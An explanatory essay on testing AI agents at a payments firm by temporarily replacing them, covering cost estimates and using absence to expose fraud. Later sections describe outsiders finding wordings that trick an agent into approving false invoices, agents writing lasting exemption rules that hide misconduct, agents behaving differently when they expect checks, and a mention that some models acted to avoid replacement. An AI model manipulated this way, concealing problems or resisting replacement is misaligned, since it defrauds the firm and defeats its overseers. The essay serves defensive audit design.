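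If reviewers check only 100 invoices a week, the margin is about $154. The true growth could then be anywhere from $69 a week, which makes the best interval between drills 180 weeks, to $377 a week, which makes it 77. To measure the lasting gap, the firm also needs to check nearly 600 invoices from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 98% and 95%.

Rare events make the problem worse, as research on Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT shows. The country's data protection authority blocked the chatbot over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. ChatGPT was only a few months old, and programmers used it as an assistant, so the results don't measure what a firm would lose by going without an agent today. But three analyses of the ban reached different answers, and the reasons they differ are useful for anyone planning a drill.

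*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. Output here means releases of finished software on GitHub. On an average day, 2.4% of the users who listed an employer or other organization published a release, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.2 points, which is a drop of 9% to 91%. Total activity didn't change significantly, and neither did releases by users who listed no organization.

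Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it began. This time they looked at whether a user produced any output on a given day and found no significant overall effect. Among less experienced users, the daily chance of producing something rose by about 2 percentage points from an average of 23%. However, Italian users as a group closed fewer issues (bug reports and change requests).

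Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. They found that the amount of code each user contributed dropped 6.4% in Italy. The drop was 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and their contributions had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant change.

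Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Kreitmeir and Raschky's short window. But they also estimate a 7.9% drop in the first week of the ban, which covers almost the same days as the four-day study, and this suggests that the window is only part of the reason. The measures probably matter too. A programmer who makes two changes a day instead of six still counts as active in one study but shows a large drop in the other. The studies also differ in their comparison countries and in how they separate experienced from inexperienced users.

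Bonabi and colleagues' estimates also varied by week, with drops of 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4% in the four weeks of the ban. A one-week drill could have produced any of these, so a firm should decide before a drill what it will count and over which weeks. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick the result it prefers afterwards.

Some Italians also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, so the measured effects may be too small. In a drill, staff could likewise paste difficult invoices into a chatbot on their own phones. The firm should ask them about this without threatening punishment, because otherwise it will underestimate its dependence on the agent.

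Financial markets provide two more estimates from the same year. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during the ban the market reaction was about 9% worse for Italian firms with high exposure to generative AI than for those with low exposure. That figure reflects investors' expectations, and they may have expected the ban to last much longer than four weeks, so it doesn't measure lost work. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading declined during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) puts the drop at roughly 6% on the New York Stock Exchange during eight major outages. This shows that investors were using ChatGPT, but a delayed trade may cost very little, so the 6% can't be converted into a replacement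 cost.

### From one agent to all of them

Cheng also told Lee that losing a single AI tool is now less of a threat to markets because large financial institutions use several. Similarly, losing one agent is less of a threat to a firm while its other agents keep working, so the firm can't estimate the cost of losing ten agents by multiplying the cost of a one-agent drill by ten.

Suppose the firm has ten agents like the one in the example, and its staff can correct 300 errors a week. In normal times the agents make 200. The table shows how many errors would be waiting for correction after a swap:

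| End of week | One agent replaced | All ten replaced |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 60 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 0 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 0 | 2,900 |

If the firm replaces one agent, the staff catch up within three weeks, but if it replaces all ten, they never do, because the stand-ins still make 500 errors a week after settling in. In this example, the firm can replace at most three agents at once without the staff falling permanently behind. With four replaced, the agents together settle at 320 errors a week, and the backlog keeps growing. The firm would not learn this from drills that replace one agent at a time unless it also recorded how much of its staff's spare time each drill used.

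Replacing two agents together can show whether doing so costs more than replacing each separately. If two agents cost $10,200 each to replace separately but $23,000 together, the combination adds $2,600. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so if every pair added that much, the total would be $219,000 instead of $102,000. That total still leaves out costs that appear only when three or more agents are missing at once. The firm should test pairs that share the same staff or pass work to each other, since these are the most likely to add costs.

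Changing everything at once could reduce some costs, because it removes misunderstandings between old and new agents. But this saving is unlikely to make up for a shortage of staff.

A stand-in may also fail at the same time as the model it replaces. On September 3, 2026, outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI reported a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing center that also affected partners using the center. Public information didn't establish a common cause, but a firm that had planned to replace Claude with ChatGPT could still have lost both for part of the morning.

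CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) put the cost of recent technology outages, including one at Microsoft, at more than $6 billion for the United States. That total gives some idea of what happens when many systems fail, but it isn't specific to AI agents, and a firm can't work out its own share from it. The firm would do better to price one drill in which none of its AI stand-ins is available, and start by measuring how many invoices its staff can process by hand.

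## Whether an absence exposes misconduct

Taking employees away from their posts can reduce misconduct in three ways. Some frauds need daily upkeep and fail when the person who maintains them is away. Others never begin because the employee expects a successor to see the work. And an employee who is already hiding bad news may report it before leaving, since it would look worse coming from the successor.

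The evidence on all three comes from people and apparently not from AI agents, so the payments firm has to work out which would carry over to its agent. Misconduct by the agent may come from its own dishonesty, or from an employee or outsider who has learned to manipulate it into paying the wrong people.

### Jérôme Kerviel's cancelled trades

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had bet €49 billion on a rise in stock indexes. Closing the position cost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profits he had hidden the year before. *Mission Green* (2008), the summary of the bank's own inquiry, describes how he concealed his bets.

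Kerviel entered fictitious trades that seemed to offset the real ones, so the bank's systems showed little risk. Nobody on the other side could confirm a fictitious trade, so he gave many of them a start date well in the future. Banks confirm such trades only a few days before they start, and he cancelled each one before then and entered another. The inspectors counted 947 of these trades. He also hid his profits with temporary adjustments, which the bank checked only at the end of the month.

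This kind of concealment requires the trader to act by particular dates. If Kerviel had been away and without access when a fictitious trade came up for confirmation, the bank would have asked another company about a trade that company had never made. An absence over the end of a month could have left a colleague to explain one of the adjustments. A short break was safer because he could give the fictitious trades dates that fell after his return. He told investigators that he took only four days of holiday in 2007 and that this should have alerted his managers, according to ENN's *Kerviel says SocGen must have known of his trades*. One manager had asked him four times about his reluctance to take leave, but accepted his explanation that there had been a death in the family. The Independent also reported that Britain's financial regulator was concerned that some London banks still did not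 enforce two consecutive weeks of leave.

Staff calculating how much capital the bank had to hold caught Kerviel when they noticed a huge exposure from eight of his trades and asked about them. The case shows why a trader whose concealment needs upkeep avoids leave. A long absence would probably have exposed him sooner, but nobody tried one. The inquiry is the bank's account of its own failure, however, and Kerviel has said that his superiors must have known. If they did, a stand-in's report might have changed nothing.

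An absence removes a check if the absent person was the one doing the checking. Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank took more than two months to replace him. During that time Kerviel approved the monthly results of his own main account and built up a bet of €5.5 billion. If the payments firm removes its reconciliation agent for a month, the stand-in has to do the reconciling, or the payments agent runs unsupervised for that month.

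A trading assistant entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors left it to the courts to decide whether the assistant had colluded. Anyone who keeps entering trades on request can hide a colleague's fraud while the colleague is on holiday, whether or not they know what the trades are for. A scheduled job or a second copy of an agent can do the same while the agent is absent.

### The fraud examiners' figures

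*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In 27% of the cases, the organization already had job rotation or mandatory vacation when the fraud occurred. The median loss at these organizations was $65,000, 49% less than the $128,000 at the others. The median fraud lasted 8 months with such a policy and 12 months without one.

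The sample contains only detected frauds, so these figures do not measure what the policy achieves. Suppose a firm without rotation detects three frauds of $50,000, $130,000 and $400,000. With rotation, it would also have found two smaller frauds of $20,000 and $40,000. The median detected fraud falls from $130,000 to $50,000, even though the thieves stole the same amount in both cases. The sample can also understate the benefit, since frauds the policy deters never appear in it.

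Organizations with the policy also tend to have other controls. Of organizations with at least 100 employees, 32% had the policy, compared with 8% of smaller ones, and the larger organizations were also more likely to have each of the other 17 controls in the report. Size alone explains little of the difference in losses, because median losses ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000 across the size groups. The other controls are a bigger problem for the comparison. For example, surprise audits were associated with 50% lower losses, and an organization that requires vacations may well run those too.

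Employee support programs show roughly how misleading such comparisons can be. ACFE found that organizations with these programs had 36% lower median losses. Helping staff with personal difficulties may keep a few of them from stealing, but it does little to expose theft, so much of the 36% probably comes from these organizations being better run. If all of it does, and firms that rotate staff have the same advantage, the policy itself would reduce median losses by about 20% (0.51 / 0.64 ≈ 0.80). The difference in duration is a little more persuasive, since organizations with support programs did not find frauds any faster than others.

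ACFE also lists refusal to take vacations as a warning sign. Cases with this sign had a median loss of $250,000, compared with $104,000 for all cases. A refusal is a reason to check an employee's records, but it is weak evidence against them, because the report does not count honest employees who skip their vacations.

### Loan officers who expect a successor

A stronger design follows the same employees over time as their rotation dates get closer. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each month the officers rated their borrowers' risk from 1 (lowest) to 5. The bank's policy recommended moving a borrower to a new officer after three years. Because borrowers had started at different times, an officer might expect to lose one soon and keep another for years.

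The researchers compared the ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms. At the end of an officer's second year with a borrower, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, once the researchers allowed for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, with rotation close, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The same pattern appeared where no rotation followed, so the prospect of a successor was enough to produce it. A second rating, generated by computer without the officers' judgment, showed no such pattern, so it is unlikely that the borrowers had simply become easier to rate.

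The officers had good reason to report bad news before a successor did. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed 15% fewer firms, but the damage to an officer's career was two to four times as large when a successor exposed the bad news. The oldest quarter of the officers did not respond to rotation, perhaps because their reputations were already settled.

Hertzberg and colleagues explain this with a model in which officers are either skilled or unskilled, with equal probability. A skilled officer makes a sound loan with probability p and notices a bad one with probability q. For an unskilled officer, the probabilities are 1 − p and 1 − q. When an officer reports a bad loan, the chance that the officer is skilled is

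(1 − p)q / ((1 − p)q + p(1 − q))

With invented values of p = 0.8 and q = 0.75, this is 43%. If the bank expects officers to hide bad news, it learns nothing from silence and leaves its estimate at 50%, so the officer stays silent. With rotation, a successor has a 50% chance of noticing the bad loan, in which case the bank's estimate of the first officer drops to 20%. Otherwise it rises to 60%. Silence now leads to an average of 40%, which is below the 43% from reporting, so the officer does better by reporting. But if q is only 0.6, reporting leaves the officer at 27%, and hiding the loan is still the better choice even with rotation.

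The threat also depends on what a successor can prove. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied crop loans at an Indian bank that moved its officers after about three years. The borrowers were farmers without financial records, and each loan ran for 12 months with a single repayment at the end. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones. The increase was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. Loans from this period did worse even when the officer unexpectedly stayed and handled them to the end. Officers apparently chose borrowers less carefully when they expected somebody else to deal with the result.

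Yet the same officers became less willing to lend to people with past defaults, which a successor could see in the bank's files. Rotation improved their decisions when the bank had recorded the relevant information, but worsened them when it hadn't. An AI agent usually leaves more records than these officers did, but some records, such as a note that a deposit was "agreed by phone", are no easier to check than a farmer's reputation.

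### Bribery with changing partners

Corruption often depends on two people trusting each other, and rotation separates them. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested this in a game at the University of Bonn. One player, acting as a firm, could offer a bribe to another, acting as an official. The official then made either an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 talers (the game's currency), or a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30. A corrupt decision also took 3 talers from each of the 16 other players.

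The official received three times what the firm paid, so after a bribe of 6 talers and a fee of 2, each ended up with 48. Together they gained 24 talers and cost the others 48. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned.

When the same pairs played together for 30 rounds, firms offered officials an average of 2.93 talers in bribes, and officials made the corrupt decision in 43.3% of rounds. When players changed partners at random every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and the share of corrupt decisions to 14.3%. Firms could no longer reward an official in the next round, and officials returned fewer favors even after taking a bribe. The fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to fixed or changing partners, but the software was the same and only the instructions about partners differed.

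In later experiments, rotation reduced corruption more consistently among officials than among firms. According to *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favors less often to strangers, and German firms also offered fewer bribes. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), where officials had committed themselves to returning favors, rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

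A real office can't introduce a stranger for every decision, and a determined firm can find out who the new official is. Abbink describes the random pairing as an idealized version of rotation, and the experiment leaves out the costs of rotation, such as training.

### What a successor doesn't know

One of those costs is the loss of what the previous employee knew about clients, which helps explain why borrowers missed more payments while their loan officer was on leave. But some of those missed payments may reflect problems that the officer had hidden. In an earlier version of that research, *Does Soft Information Matters?*, Drexler and Schoar (2011) found that missed payments rose sharply after the bank fired an officer. They suggest that the replacement had an incentive to report the bad loans. Large borrowers with good credit scores also missed more payments when their officer was away,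 which may mean that the officer had been hiding their difficulties. The payments firm should therefore find out what caused an extra problem in a drill before adding it to the replacement cost.

### Faults that work without the agent

Kerviel had to keep replacing his false trades before routine checks reached them. An agent that can write software or payment rules may not need to be present for its misconduct to continue. Suppose somebody persuades the payments agent to exempt one supplier from the usual match between invoices and orders. If the agent applies the exemption from memory each time, the payments stop when the agent leaves, and the supplier has to complain or give up. But if the agent has written the exemption into the accounting system, the payments continue. The stand-in never sees them, and a longer absence would not expose them.

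The firm therefore has to combine the absence with a review of what the incumbent left behind. Auditors should list every lasting change that the agent, or any job it created, has made since the last review, including changes to code, payment rules, approval limits, suppliers' bank details, access rights and instructions to other agents. For each change, they should find out who asked for it and check that this person had the authority to do so. They should work from system logs that the agent can't edit, since its own notes may leave something out.

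If the list is long, a replay can show which rules matter most. On a copy of the system, the firm reruns the last quarter's 39,000 invoices with all the agent's rules switched off and sees which payments no longer go out. It then has to find the rule behind each one. Switching off one rule at a time can miss it, because two rules may exempt the same supplier, so removing only one changes nothing. Switching on one rule at a time can also miss it. If one rule marks an invoice as approved and another pays everything with that mark, neither releases the money alone. The firm should use both methods. It should also have someone read the rules, because a replay can't trigger a rule that waits for an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a supplier's first invoice above $50,000.

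Auditors can do much of this review while the agent is still working. The absence helps because the agent can't restore a rule or add a new one while they are looking. But if the agent can change the systems it works in, and the firm has the resources for only a drill or a review, the firm should probably start with the review.

### Deterring the agent and the people behind it

A trader who expects a successor in June may decide in March not to start a fraud. An agent can be deterred in this way only if it has information about the successor and takes it into account when it acts. An agent that pays a forged invoice because it misread an email isn't weighing the risk of discovery, so the prospect of a drill won't stop it.

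In tests, some AI models have acted to avoid being replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI both state in their published guidelines that their models should not try to avoid shutdown. Those guidelines describe the developers' aims, so a firm still has to check how its own agent behaves.

A firm can test whether an agent behaves differently when it expects a check by using a copy of the system with 200 invoices that the firm knows are flawed. It gives one copy of the agent no notice, tells a second that another agent will check its work next week, and only reminds a third to be careful. Suppose the first copy wrongly approves 30 invoices and the second only 12. If the third also approves about 12, the notice probably worked as a reminder. If the third approves 28, the expectation of a check made the difference. A firm would welcome that result with an employee as successful deterrence, but with an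 agent it is a warning, because the agent can evidently recognize flawed invoices and approves them anyway when it doesn't expect a check.

Deterrence works more reliably on the people who exploit an agent. An outsider who has found a wording that gets false invoices approved is in a similar position to a briber with a friendly official. Suppose it takes $10,000 worth of effort to find the wording, which then brings in $500 a week. Over 100 weeks with the same model, the outsider collects $50,000. If the firm switches to a different model every 13 weeks, the wording may earn only $6,500 before it stops working, and the effort isn't worthwhile. (A fresh copy of the same model would probably fall for the same wording.)

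But frequent rotation is an expensive way to achieve this. At the $10,200 per replacement in the small firm's example, seven changes in 100 weeks would cost $71,400, more than the fraud. Sending a random 5% of invoices to a second model all year would be cheaper. If an outsider submits one false invoice a week, there is a 93% chance that at least one goes to the second model within a year. This resembles Abbink's random pairing more closely than a quarterly change does, because the outsider never knows which model will read the next invoice.

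### Asking for bad news first

The Argentine loan officers reported bad news to protect their careers. An agent has no career to protect, but the manager who chose it does, and may play down its mistakes for the same reasons an officer keeps quiet about a bad loan. The evidence on early reporting therefore applies most directly to the people responsible for agents. A firm can use it by putting a different manager in charge of each drill and rotating the people who oversee the agents.

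The firm can also ask the agent every month, whether or not a drill is coming, to list past payments that a successor would be likely to question. Suppose a stand-in later finds 20 doubtful payments, and 14 of them were on the incumbent's last list. Auditors should check the incumbent's logs for evidence that it had noticed problems with the other six. If it had, it either concealed them or reported badly, and the firm needs to find out which.

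If managers rewrite an agent's instructions or change its version every time it reports many problems, they will end up with the version that reports the fewest. They should instead judge the agent by the share of real problems it disclosed.

### What to compare during the absence

During the drill, the stand-in does the daily work and marks whatever it can't explain. Auditors then investigate the marked items, because a stand-in that investigates them itself may accept the first plausible answer.

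| What changes | Possible innocent reason | What auditors should check |
|---|---|---|
| The stand-in refuses a payment that the incumbent used to make | An agreement that nobody wrote down | The contract, or the person who made the agreement |
| Two records no longer match | A payment is still in transit | The bank's confirmation and the supplier's own statement |
| A regular request stops, or a new one starts | A quiet month, or a supplier who used to get an automatic answer | The supplier, through contact details from the original contract |

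*Unexplained exceptions* will mostly be harmless. Suppose 20 of the 10,200 invoices in a 17-day drill are improper. The stand-in refuses 16 of them, but it also wrongly refuses 5% of the proper ones, or 509. Only about 3% of the invoices it refuses are then improper. Auditors can shorten the work by grouping the refusals by supplier, since one unwritten agreement may explain 30 of them. They should start with large sums, recently changed bank accounts and suppliers whose goods or services nobody at the firm can identify.

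*Unreconciled records* need an explanation from outside the incumbent's files. At Société Générale, staff noticed many of Kerviel's discrepancies but accepted his explanations, some of which he supported with forged emails. In one case, they closed the matter after receiving an email saying that a trade would be cancelled. The risk department blamed recurring problems with recording trades in the computer systems, an explanation that will seem even more plausible when the incumbent is an AI agent. The bank also had no check on cancelled or modified trades. The payments firm should therefore list every entry that the incumbent cancelled or changed in the weeks before the absence, and should keep an item open even if the entry that caused it has disappeared.

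Requests that start during the absence may come from people the incumbent agent had been putting off. A supplier might ask about a refund the agent had promised every month for half a year. A person should answer these questions quickly. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's sample, and almost a third of the tips came from customers and vendors.

*Requests that stop* are easier to overlook, because nobody complains about an invoice that doesn't arrive. A supplier that exists only on paper may stop billing when the agent that approved its invoices is absent. But real suppliers also have gaps between invoices. If 400 suppliers each send an average of one invoice a week at random times, about 11 of them will send nothing during a 25-day absence. If the firm repeats the absence later, the expected number that send nothing both times by chance is only 0.3. It is therefore worth visiting the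 address of a supplier that bills steadily while the incumbent is working but stops during both absences.
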